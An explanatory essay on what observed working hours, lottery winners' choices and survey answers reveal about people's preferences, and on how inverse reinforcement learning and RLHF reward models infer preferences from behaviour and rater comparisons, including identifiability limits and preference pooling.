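Such rules seem to affect many people. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) uses a German household survey in which people say how many hours they would choose to work, given that their income would change too. In 2019, full-time employees worked 42.7 hours a week on average and wanted to work 37.5. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, nearly a quarter wanted no change, and fewer than one in ten wanted more.

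If these answers are accurate, a German who works 43 hours a week has not shown that she prefers 43 hours to 37, because her employer may not offer 37. But the gap may not bother her much. Jarosch and colleagues used a standard model of labour supply to estimate how much workers would pay to work exactly the hours they want. The average was 28 euros a week, or about 5.5% of take-home pay, but half would pay less than about 8 euros.

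Another large German survey, the Mikrozensus, produces very different results. It asks whether people would like to reduce their hours for correspondingly lower earnings and, separately, whether they would like to increase them. About 90% say no to both. Jarosch and colleagues suspect that people think they are being asked whether they are actually trying to change their hours, whereas they answer "if you could choose" without considering their employer. If so, both surveys could be right, since someone can want a 37-hour week without looking for one.

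Americans don't fit the pattern. In an April 2024 survey by Jarosch and colleagues, more than 40% of full-time workers wanted more hours at the same hourly pay, and a little over 20% wanted fewer.

Americans' behaviour also provides evidence. In *Work Hours Mismatch*, Lachowska, Mas and colleagues (2024) used pay records from Washington State to see which employers people voluntarily left and which they joined. Among employers that paid similar wages, workers tended to move to those with longer hours. From these moves, the researchers estimate that mid-career workers would do an extra hour for only 50% to 60% of their usual wage. Actual hours differed from workers' ideal hours by about 15% on average, and were usually too short, especially for low-wage workers.

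What Americans say about their working hours matches what they do. Wanting more hours also doesn't conflict with wanting to stop working. A cashier may ask for extra shifts because her rent is due and still be glad to give up the job for a guaranteed income.

### Colleagues, norms and benefits

Even people who can choose their hours take other people's hours into account. In 1976 the economist George Akerlof described how this can lead to a rat race. If an employer can't tell which employees are the most committed, it may treat long hours as a sign of commitment. Everybody who wants promotion then works longer than they would like, and anyone who cuts back alone looks less committed. Jarosch and colleagues cite a study that found this kind of overwork in law firms.

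A lawyer who stays at her desk until nine reveals that she would rather stay than fall behind her colleagues. She might still vote for a rule that sent everyone home at six. Her behaviour is evidence of what she wants given what the others do, which may be very different from the working life she would choose for the whole firm.

Norms can also affect choices when nobody is watching. Oh (2020), in *Does Identity Affect Labor Supply*, made real job offers to casual labourers in rural India. Each offer combined a standard manufacturing task with an additional task, which the worker would do in private. Workers were 23 percentage points less likely to accept if the additional task was associated with another caste. Someone who only saw the refusals might conclude that these workers disliked the task or didn't need the money.

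The expectation that working-age adults should have a job could similarly keep someone at work who would enjoy being free. It is less clear that her choice would be a mistake, because she may share the norm and think she ought to earn her living.

A job may also come with benefits that a person loses by leaving. Suppose the man who earns $40,000 also gets health insurance from his employer, worth $10,000 to him. If he wins $30,000 a year, he has $80,000 in pay, insurance and prize money if he works and $30,000 if he quits, so he leaves only if d exceeds 0.98. Workers in Jacobs's survey would have kept benefits such as their pension. If the man could also keep his insurance, he would accept the $30,000 offer whenever d exceeded 0.22. The insurance makes him more willing to accept the offer and less willing to quit after a win, though he likes the work itself as much as before.

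There is little direct evidence on how many people stay in work for this reason. Lachowska and colleagues did adjust for the better benefits that tend to come with longer hours, and workers still favoured the longer hours. Benefits therefore don't fully explain why those workers moved.

### Habit

People may also go to work out of habit. Cefala, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Habit Formation in Labor Supply*, tested this with 225 casual labourers in Chennai, India, who look for work at a street corner in the morning. For seven weeks, the researchers paid some of them 50 rupees, about 12% of a day's earnings, for each day they arrived by 8 a.m. The others received the same amounts on average without having to come, so that differences in income wouldn't distort the comparison.

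The payments raised attendance by 26%. After they stopped, the workers who had earned them still turned up 18% more often than the others over the next eight weeks, and were employed about 10% more. They were more likely to agree that going to the corner was something they did "without thinking", but they hadn't become more optimistic about finding a job. They also became more open to regular work, with 32% saying they would accept a six-day contract that penalised absences, compared with 15% of the others.

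A few weeks of small payments changed both what these men did and what they said they would accept. An observer who arrived in the eighth week would have inferred a stronger taste for work and could not have known where it came from. The woman who longs to stop working has had twenty years to form such a habit.

The habit was fragile, however. Once a holiday, bad weather or some other disruption had kept workers away, the difference in attendance vanished immediately. This makes habit a better explanation for why people stay in ordinary jobs than for why they stay after a big lottery win, which would make most people reconsider whether to work. Findings about men with irregular work in Chennai may also not apply to office workers with permanent contracts.

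### Wrong forecasts

To choose between working and not working, people have to predict how they would feel if they stopped. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) concludes that people are good at predicting whether an event will make them feel better or worse, but much poorer at predicting how strongly. The choice to work often depends on that strength. If the man who won $30,000 a year would really gain 0.9 from not working but expects to gain only 0.5, he will stay at work and be worse off. If a pollster had asked him beforehand what he would do after such a win, he would have said that he would keep working, so his words would match his behaviour even though both were mistaken.

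A German study by Abolhassani and Alessie compared the life satisfaction that 10,275 people aged 50 to 70 predicted for five years ahead with what they later reported. According to *Study Abolhassani & Alessie (2013)* in the World Database of Happiness, predictions were off by two points or more on an 11-point scale for 16.0% of those still employed five years later, 17.7% of those who had chosen to retire, and 30.1% of those who had retired involuntarily.

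People who chose to retire therefore predicted their future almost as well as people who kept working. Those who retired involuntarily did worse, perhaps because they hadn't expected to retire rather than because they misjudged what retirement is like.

This is mildly reassuring about people who choose to leave work. It can't show how many people stay in work because they wrongly expect to be miserable without it, since those people never retire early and so never discover the mistake. It also doesn't show how well a 45-year-old would predict the next twenty years.

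### Sen's objection to reading welfare from choice

So far, the difficulty has been that people choose from limited options or make mistakes. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought there was a problem even when people choose freely and know what they are doing.

Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, whatever the person's motives. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the person's own welfare is only one. A person's choices can be consistent and still not show what is good for that person.

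In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if other people's suffering upsets her and she feels better when she relieves it. She acts from commitment if she does what she thinks is right even though she expects to be worse off. If one nurse stays on a short-staffed ward out of sympathy and another stays out of commitment, their timesheets will be the same, but the first is happier for having stayed, while the second may be exhausted and wish she were at home.

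If the committed nurse says that she would love to stop working and then signs up for another year, she hasn't contradicted herself. She was talking about what she would enjoy, and she signed up because she thinks she should. An economist could answer that she prefers to do her duty. We can use "prefer" that way, but then the statement that people choose what they prefer is true by definition, and it no longer implies that their choices make their lives go better.

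### Five warning signs

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) accept that choices are often good evidence of people's interests, but identify five conditions that make a gap between the two more likely. People may passively accept a default, face a complicated decision, have little experience of the options, be swayed by marketing, or have to weigh drawbacks now against benefits later.

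Most of their evidence comes from retirement saving. At four American companies, when new employees had to sign up for the pension plan, between 25% and 43% had joined by six months. When the companies enrolled everyone automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. So many people's real interests probably didn't depend on whether they had to sign up or opt out.

Leaving work meets several of these conditions. A permanent contract continues until somebody ends it, pension rules are complicated, and most people retire only once.

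People can also fail to follow their plans because the effort comes before the benefit. Beshears and colleagues give an example that also fits looking for a new job. Suppose an evening of writing applications takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a month later, and a person gives anything in the future half the weight of anything today. When she plans to do it next week, both are in the future, so she compares 2 with 3 and decides to go ahead. When the evening comes, the effort is immediate, so she compares 4 with 3 and watches television instead. This can happen every week for years, so she can sincerely plan to leave her job and still never send an application.

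Self-control problems can make people work less than they want, as well as more. In *Self Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan ran a year-long experiment with data-entry workers, who could choose a contract that cut their pay for low output and offered nothing extra for high output. They chose it 36% of the time. Since the contract could only reduce their pay, the most likely reason for choosing it is that they expected to slack off and wanted to make themselves work harder.

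Beshears and colleagues suggest giving more weight to choices that people had to make actively and to choices made by experienced people. An employee who has tried both a four-day and a five-day week, and has to state each year which she wants, would meet both conditions. Her choice would be much better evidence than the twenty years of full-time work by the woman who longs to stop.

### But isn't talk cheap?

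Economists have long replied that choices have real consequences and statements usually don't. By this reasoning, taking a pay cut to get a simpler life is better evidence of wanting one than saying so in a survey.

People's words and behaviour can contradict each other. At one company that Beshears and colleagues describe, two-thirds of employees said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months. Almost none of them did, so predictions based on their stated plans would nearly always have been wrong.

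But the employees' failure to act doesn't prove that they were happy with their savings. Beshears and colleagues point out that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year while trying to quit. A day without cigarettes is unpleasant enough to suggest that many of them meant it. People can also act to impress others, as the lawyer who stays until nine does. Beshears and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't take people's statements at face value, but that it would be strange to work out what someone wants without considering their own view.

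High stakes can't make up for a lack of options or knowledge either. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of economists who use the extra pay in dangerous jobs to estimate how much people value a longer life. The stakes are very high, but the people who take such jobs are unusual, and they have to judge small changes in the risk of death, which most people do badly.

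A choice with real stakes is most convincing when the person also knows the options well and is free to choose either, as when the refugees in Bangladesh chose to keep working without pay.

### Which conflicts remain?

The biggest lottery winners are a useful check because their winnings make most of the arithmetic above irrelevant. The 43 biggest winners in Massachusetts received about nine times their previous earnings every year. If the value of money is logarithmic, anyone who would leave work for a guaranteed 90% of their salary or less should quit after such a win. About 65% of the workers in Jacobs's survey said they would leave on those terms, but only about 40% of the winners who would otherwise have been earning actually stopped working. If the value of extra money falls faster than the logarithm implies, the predicted share is even higher and the gap is wider.

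This could be a real conflict, with people overestimating how ready they are to leave. But some of Jacobs's respondents may have meant to leave their job and earn money in another way, and in the Massachusetts figures anyone with any earnings counts as still working. The prizes were taxable and stopped after twenty years, and 43 people from one state are hard to compare with the respondents to an international survey. A proper test would be to ask people what they would do with a particular prize and then follow the ones who win it.

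Broken plans are a clearer case. A woman might resolve every January to take all her paid holiday and still have half of it left every December. Habit or pressure at work might explain this, but money and fixed hours don't, because she had the same options when she made the plan and when she dropped it.

People's feelings also still conflict with their other judgements. Workers can be absorbed in a task and still wish they were doing something else, and unemployed people can enjoy their days but be dissatisfied with their lives. Knowing which options these people had wouldn't remove either conflict, because neither depends on a choice they made.

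## What can a learner infer from the hours people work?

A person's working hours depend on what she wants, what employers offer and how well she chooses between the offers. A program that learns from behaviour has data only on the hours. It can infer what she wants if its assumptions about the offers and how she chooses are correct, but it can't check all of those assumptions from her behaviour.

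### From choices to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning usually allows for slips by assuming only that people are more likely to pick better options. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use the standard formula for this. In its simplest form, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, and the sum is over every option c′ in the choice set. The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the option with the highest reward.

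Suppose the reward, including pay, is 0 for having no job, 3 for a 30-hour week and 2 for a 40-hour week, but employers offer only 40-hour jobs. If β is 1, the share of workers who choose 40 hours over no job is exp(2) / (exp(0) + exp(2)), or 88%.

A program that knows the choice set can reverse this calculation. About 7.4 times as many people chose 40 hours as chose no job, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so the program correctly infers that the reward for 40 hours is higher by 2. It can't infer the reward for 30 hours, because nobody could choose that option. It also can infer only the difference between the two rewards, because adding 10 to both would produce the same shares.

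The formula doesn't explain why 12% turned the job down. As Rawat and Rust describe, economists usually assume that these people chose what was best for them, for reasons the researcher can't see, such as a sick parent at home. Some machine learning methods treat the same choices as errors. Both assumptions give the same numbers, but an assistant that accepted the first would leave these people alone, while one that accepted the second might nag them to apply for jobs.

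### Options that nobody offered

Suppose the program wrongly assumes that everyone could have worked 30 hours. If it observes 100 workers and none of them works 30 hours, it could infer with fair confidence that fewer than 3% would ever choose to, which puts the reward for 30 hours below about −1.4. It would conclude that people would rather have no job than a 30-hour week, even though they like the 30-hour week best. An assistant that relied on this result might turn down a 30-hour job that its user would have wanted.

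A few part-time jobs don't correct the mistake. If one worker in ten could choose 30 hours, about 7% of all workers would choose it. The program would then estimate the reward for 30 hours at about −0.45, which is still worse than no job. Roughly two-thirds of workers would need that option before the program ranked 30 hours above 40.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from travel, warns that a learned reward can wrongly include the effects of constraints and beliefs that the model leaves out. In the example, the program has attributed the effect of an employers' rule to a dislike among workers.

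Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in small simulated grids. A simulated person demonstrated a route past patches of lava, and a program inferred what the person cared about and planned its own route. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward lost because the program assumed the wrong choice set. In the cases that resemble the fixed-hours example, the assumed set included all the person's real options plus a better one that the person didn't have. Average regret was 0.23, but the median was zero, so the mistake often did no harm.

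Average regret was nine times as high when the program also left out some of the person's real options. In the worst cases it learned the opposite of the person's real preference. Suppose a woman who wants short hours can choose only between 40 and 60 hours a week, and takes 40. If the program assumes that her options were 20, 30 and 40, her choice looks like the longest week available, and the program infers that she likes long hours.

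Freedman and colleagues suggest that a program should err towards assuming too many options, which makes these reversals rarer. That advice is less helpful for work, because a longer list will include many working weeks that no employer offers, and the program will then repeat the mistake it made with the 30-hour week. It would be safer to find out which options workers had.

A learner can sometimes infer preferences from how options are distributed, without knowing which options each person had. Beffy, Blundell and colleagues (2019) show this in *Labour supply and taxation with restricted choices*, using a model in which workers choose from at most two offers of hours. The same reasoning works in the example. If the program has data showing that one worker in ten could choose 30 hours and that 7% of all workers do, it can infer that about 70% of those with the option took it. The formula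 then gives the correct reward of 3.

A researcher who knows people's preferences can likewise infer which hours they were offered. Usually researchers know neither the preferences nor the offers, but differences in taxes and benefits can help. Beffy and colleagues use such differences to study working-age mothers in the UK. If a benefit makes a particular number of hours very attractive to some mothers and they still don't work those hours, they may not have been offered them.

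*Hours Restrictions and Labor Supply* estimates workers' preferences together with the number of job offers they receive. In this model, the textbook worker who can choose any hours has infinitely many offers. Actual and desired hours are estimated to differ by about ten hours a week on average, so the textbook worker is a poor approximation of real workers.

People can also overlook available options. A woman may never have asked whether her employer would let her work four days a week. A list of hours worked is not enough to tell whether she prefers her current schedule or never considered the alternative. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) notes that to separate what people prefer from what they considered, economists have typically had to restrict one or the other, or rely on particular kinds of variation in the data.

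### What a lottery prize adds

Choices about work also have later consequences, which creates another ambiguity. Suppose a woman has to keep working to earn a pension, and values a reward in the next stage of life at 0.9 times the same reward now. The table shows two reward functions she might have.

| | She likes the job | She dislikes the job but wants the pension |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from working now | 2 | −7 |
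| Reward from having the pension later | 0 | 10 |
| Total value of working | 2 | −7 + 0.9 × 10 = 2 |
| Chance that she works | 88% | 88% |
| Chance that she works after winning an equal pension | 88% | 0.1% |

Not working has a reward of 0 in both columns. No amount of data on her working life before the win could distinguish them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* explains this with a theorem. A program can move reward between a step and the situation it leads to without changing anybody's choices. If the program is given what each action leads to and how much the person discounts the future, this is the only ambiguity left under the noisy-choice formula.

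A lottery prize can help a learner infer why someone works, because it changes what happens if she quits while presumably leaving her tastes the same. If she likes the job, she will probably carry on, and if she wanted only the pension, she will almost certainly stop. Because chance decides who wins, the learner can treat winners and non-winners as similar people in different environments. Among the biggest Massachusetts winners who would otherwise have been earning, around four in ten stopped working, so neither explanation fits everyone.

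Rolland and colleagues worked out when a program can recover a reward function, up to a constant, from people's choices in two environments. Even if the people share a reward function and follow the noisy-choice model, the consequences of their actions must differ in enough ways between the environments. They give a test for this that a computer can run on tables of what each action leads to. In practice, the size of the difference also matters. A prize worth $1,900 a year barely changes the consequences of quitting, so a program would need data on a huge number of winners to learn much from it.

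They also prove that no number of environments is enough if the model includes something, such as age, that changes regardless of what people do or of anything else in the model. The program then can't learn whether a woman would rather be 50 or 60. This matters less for choices about work, because she can't choose her age and the program can still learn whether she would rather work or not at either age.

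The program could still go wrong by fixing the reward for having no job at 0 at every age. Rawat and Rust call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous". Unemployed people become more satisfied when they retire, which suggests that being without a job feels better at 66 than at 60. If the program doesn't allow for this change, it will instead infer a sudden dislike of work.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under all the standard models of choice, a reward function learned in one environment may lead to the wrong behaviour in another, even if the two environments are almost the same. This is a worst-case result, but the pension example shows that the problem can arise in an ordinary working life. A program that learned from salaried workers that people like their jobs could give very bad advice to someone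 who has just inherited a fortune.

### Separating wants from mistakes

So far the program has been given a model of how people turn wants into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what it can learn without one. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The program has only the behaviour, p(R), from which to infer both R and p.

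Suppose a woman has won so much money that her wage no longer matters, and she still goes to work. Her choice has at least three plausible interpretations.

| Reading | Reward from working | Reward from not working | What else affects her choice | Net pull towards work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes work | 2 | 0 | Nothing | 2 |
| She dislikes work but follows a norm | −1 | 1 | Feeling that she ought to have a job adds 4 to working | 2 |
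| She misjudges leisure | 2 | 4 | She expects leisure to be worth 0 instead of 4 | 2 |

With β at 1, she has an 88% chance of working under all three readings. Bigger prizes wouldn't separate the readings, because each adds the same 2 to whatever the money contributes. Yet if she likes work, she needs no help, whereas if she misjudges leisure, she might benefit from a few months off.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can fit any behaviour, given a suitable planner. This ambiguity is worse than the one in the pension example, because observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily reduce it.

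Choosing the simplest explanation may not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. One is that the woman wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does. Another is that she always wants to do exactly what she is doing, and a third is that she always wants the opposite and gets it wrong every time. Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible explanation also has to specify details such as how badly she misjudges leisure, so it is probably longer.

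Simplicity can't even settle whether she likes or dislikes something. Let −p be a planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

−p(−R) = p(R)

A woman who loves her job and chooses well behaves exactly like a woman who hates it and reliably chooses what is worst for her. The second explanation is only slightly longer, because it adds little more than a minus sign.

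The part of this argument about simplicity is less secure than the rest, because the results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are long without proving it. The absurd explanations are also easy to exclude if we assume that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. But that assumption isn't enough to decide between the three readings in the table, any of which we might say about a friend.

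Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a program needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake, and that it can't get all of these from observation. They think people understand one another because they share such assumptions. If the woman who follows a norm shares it, her sense of duty arguably belongs in her reward function. If she is only afraid of what the neighbours would say, an assistant might treat the norm as pressure she would be glad to escape. The assistant can't learn which description is right from more data on her working hours.

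### Where could the missing assumptions come from?

If a program knew that people undervalue leisure by 4, it could correct for that and recover the true rewards in the third reading. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from tasks in which the rewards are already known. Researchers can create such tasks as games in which they pay people for particular results. Doing the same for careers is much harder, because nobody has a set of workers whose true rewards for working are known. We may also learn little about how people imagine twenty years of retirement from the mistakes they make in a one-hour game.

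Experience might reduce the need for a correction. A woman who chooses again after a six-month break knows more about leisure than she did before. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what is good for them. It assumes that they eventually do about as well as if they had known the best choices from the start. Even then, their behaviour generally reveals only which option they like best in each situation, not how they rank the others, because they have no reason to keep choosing those. An assistant could learn that she prefers working to a complete break, but not how much she would give up for a shorter week.

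A program can also estimate preferences and mistakes together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing characters with intended preferences. The joint estimates generally predicted new choices better than predictions that assumed the models acted optimally on those preferences. They also did better than predictions that allowed for imprecise choices but kept the intended preferences fixed.

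This is a good reason to model mistakes, but better predictions don't prove that a program has correctly separated wants from mistakes. The three readings of the lottery winner predict her behaviour equally well, so a program could forecast every hour she works and still be wrong about whether she would be happier at home.

### How wrong can the model be?

No program will have a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong value of β is harmless if the rest of the model is right. If the program assumes that β is 2 when it is really 1, it infers that 40 hours beats no job by 1 instead of 2, but it still ranks 40 hours above no job. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that a wrong β only rescales the reward.

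A program that uses the noisy-choice model can tolerate some other errors. It can still work out the best course of action if, in every situation, people choose the best available action more often than any other. That condition fails in the fixed-hours example because nobody ever chooses the best option on the program's list. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the model in which people always choose the best option tolerates no errors.

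Errors about how people discount the future are more serious. Suppose the program is given the pension's value, 10, and observes the usual 88% working. If it assumes that people value the next stage of life at 0.9 of the present, it infers a reward of −7 for the job itself. If they really value it at 0.5, the correct reward is −3, and if they ignore the future altogether, it is 2. The same behaviour can therefore imply that people dislike their job or like it, depending on a discounting assumption that programmers often choose for convenience.

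For the standard models, Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error about discounting or the consequences of actions can, in the worst case, produce a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also show that small biases can cause arbitrarily large errors. But they identify conditions they consider reasonable under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. If those conditions hold for decisions about work, a somewhat better model of how people choose should somewhat improve estimates of what they want.

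*Human irrationality* (2021) compares programs that know a simulated person's bias with programs that assume noisy choice. The wrong assumption hurt inference far more than the biases themselves did, and some biases made preferences easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away, and a program that assumes noisy choice concludes that they don't much want the larger one. It could similarly infer that a worker who never thinks beyond next month has no interest in early retirement. But Rawat and Rust cite economic models that learned from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

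A program may give no sign that its model of how people choose is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when people don't choose as the method assumes, it still produces a well-defined reward, but not necessarily the one they have.

A program can become almost certain that working is better for the woman who longs to stop. Suppose it considers only two possibilities, that working is better for her by 2 or worse by 2, and initially gives them equal probability. With β at 1, a single decision to work makes the first possibility about seven times as likely as the second. If the program counts each of her twenty years as a separate decision, the odds rise to more than 200 million billion to one. But she may not have made twenty decisions, because a permanent contract continues by default.

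*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary with the circumstances, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less. The method is meant for training chatbots on people's ratings, but it also suits employment contracts. If β were 0.05 for each year in which her contract just continued, the twenty years together would count as much as one deliberate choice. The program's conclusion that she is better off working would then be much less certain. The program would still need other evidence to tell whether she likes her job, feels obliged to have one or underestimates how much she would enjoy being free.

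## What does training on human ratings learn about work?

Much of the human feedback that shapes a chatbot comes from people who compare two answers to somebody else's question. They don't have to live with the advice they choose, the way workers have to live with their hours. Their comparisons can teach a chatbot a good deal about which advice sounds sensible, but they are weak evidence of what anyone wants from work.

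### From a rater's pick to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user writes, "I have won enough to stop working. Should I quit?" In RLHF, developers have a language model write two answers to a prompt like this. Answer A might help the user plan a resignation, while answer B suggests trying shorter hours first. A rater picks one, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers have often reduced even an eight-point scale to a win for A or B. A slight preference for A then counts as much as a strong one.

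The developers fit a reward function to many such picks, usually with the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

This is the noisy-choice formula with two options and β set to 1. If 55% of raters pick A, A's score should be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 55/45, or about 0.2. As with working hours, the picks determine only the gap between the scores.

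To estimate the scores, developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model altered to output a single number. Each pick produces a loss:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer beats rejected answer)

The loss is 0.11 if the reward model gave the chosen answer a 90% chance of winning, and 2.30 if it gave that answer a 10% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss. Because the reward model's input is the text of an answer, it can also score answers no rater has seen, including answers to questions about work that never came up in training.

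Finally, the developers train the chatbot against these scores. If λ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from its starting point, the ideal result, as Rawat sets out, is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ)

Suppose the chatbot initially gave A and B equally often, and A's score is higher by 0.2. If λ is 1, the trained chatbot will give A 55% of the time, which matches the share of raters who picked it. If λ is 0.1, it will give A 88% of the time. A narrow majority among raters can therefore turn into advice that almost every user receives. (Real training only approximates this formula.)

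### What is a pick evidence of?

Unlike an answer to the lottery question, the rater's pick is not about her own life. She might pick the answer about resigning because it is clearer, even if she is certain she would never resign herself.

The rater's choice is also not a revealed preference about work in the economist's sense, because she chooses only between two texts, and the lottery winner, not the rater, bears the consequences of the advice.

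Many of the raters' choices may have little to do with the advice. Lambert describes this kind of training as largely about style, and lists length, formatting and flattery among the things that sway raters. If answer A is warm and well organised and answer B is curt, a rater's preference for A is almost no evidence of their view on quitting.

The meaning of a pick also depends on what the developers want from the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may *extend* the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to look at. They may give *evidence* about something else, such as whether an answer is true or whether most people would find it offensive. Or they may have some *authority* to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population.

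OpenAI's researchers used raters as extensions of their own judgment when they trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and favoured raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. A rater's choice between answers about quitting would then mainly show what the researchers considered a good answer. In a 2022 project, Anthropic's researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which Coyne classes as using raters as evidence. DeepMind's researchers asked raters whether answers broke particular rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". A rater applying that rule might mark down the answer about resigning, whatever she thought of work.

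Coyne doubts that a single rater has any authority over a chatbot, but thinks a representative group might, if the developers agree to it. Such a group could reasonably decide how chatbots in general should talk about resigning, but it is less clear why the group should decide whether this particular winner resigns.

Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. The InstructGPT raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without being told by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters disagree so often. Some may be applying what they think is company policy while others give their own opinion, and the reward model treats both as the same kind of evidence.

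Developers can get closer to a personal preference by asking people which answer they would prefer to receive, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). These preferences about answers are useful for learning how someone likes to get advice. But a person can prefer to receive an encouraging letter about early retirement and still want to keep her job.

### How pooling can overrule a majority

A reward model usually learns from many raters at once, without a record of which rater made which pick. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the picks but isn't among the model's inputs, such as the rater's identity, income or mood. They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that ranks each option by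 the average share of comparisons it wins.

Suppose there are three possible answers to the lottery winner: quit, cut hours, and keep working. Suppose also that 55% of the raters rank them in that order, while the other 45% put cut hours first, keep working second, and quit last. The table shows how often each answer wins. An answer's Borda score here is the sum of its shares, which gives the same ranking as the average.

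| Answer | Wins against "quit" | Wins against "cut hours" | Wins against "keep working" | Borda score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quit | – | 55% | 55% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Cut hours | 45% | – | 100% | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| Keep working | 45% | 0% | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

"Cut hours" gets the highest score, although a majority of raters prefer "quit" to it. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters would pick "cut hours" over "quit", but only 45% did. Giving each answer a single score can't reproduce all three results, because raters all agreed about one pair but split almost evenly on the other two. If the chatbot initially gave the three answers equally often and λ is 0.2, it will end up recommending shorter hours 93% of the time and quitting 7%.

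The result also depends on whether the comparison includes "keep working", an answer that nobody ranks first. Without it, "quit" wins by 55 to 45. So the advice a lottery winner receives could depend on how often the chatbot happened to draft "keep working" during training.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 55% pretended to rank "keep working" above "cut hours", the Borda scores would be 1.10 for "quit", 1.00 for "keep working" and 0.90 for "cut hours", and their favourite, "quit", would win. Paid raters probably have little reason to do this, but users who want to change a chatbot's behaviour might.

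Pooling ratings can even reverse a preference that all the raters share. Rawat describes a proof of this by Ge and colleagues for reward functions that add up weighted features of an answer, such as its length and warmth. With some mixtures of raters, the Bradley-Terry method scores one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first.

### Is the compromise a good one?

Whether "cut hours" is the best answer depends on how strongly people feel, which the picks don't show. Suppose the 55% value quitting at 10, shorter hours at 9 and carrying on at 0, while the 45% value shorter hours at 10, carrying on at 6 and quitting at 0. Shorter hours then averages 9.45 and quitting 5.5, so shorter hours is clearly better.

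Now suppose the 55% have jobs that are making them ill, and value shorter hours at only 1. The average for shorter hours falls to 5.05, slightly below the average for quitting. They still rank the options the same way, so their picks don't change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

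Pooling ratings ranks answers by average value if the hidden differences between raters affect every answer in much the same way. That is plausible for qualities such as clarity but unlikely for advice about quitting, because people may broadly agree about shorter hours and disagree sharply about resigning.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training makes it mention the grant less. This saves the majority a few seconds but may leave poorer students unable to afford college. Similarly, if most raters came from countries where health insurance doesn't depend on a job, training could remove a warning to check one's insurance before resigning.

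People need a compromise when they have to share the result, such as a firm's closing time, but a chatbot can give different people different answers. When it knows nothing about the user, "cut hours" is a sensible suggestion, since neither group ranks it last and the user can usually still quit later. But if the user has said that her job is making her ill, she won't learn from that suggestion that most raters would have told her to leave.

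### Would the raters pick the same answer tomorrow?

All this assumes that each rater has a preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that raters often don't. People sometimes answer questions they have no opinion on, and sometimes form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A rater who has never thought about life after a big win may judge the two answers differently depending on whether the user writes "should I quit?" or "should I give up my career?".

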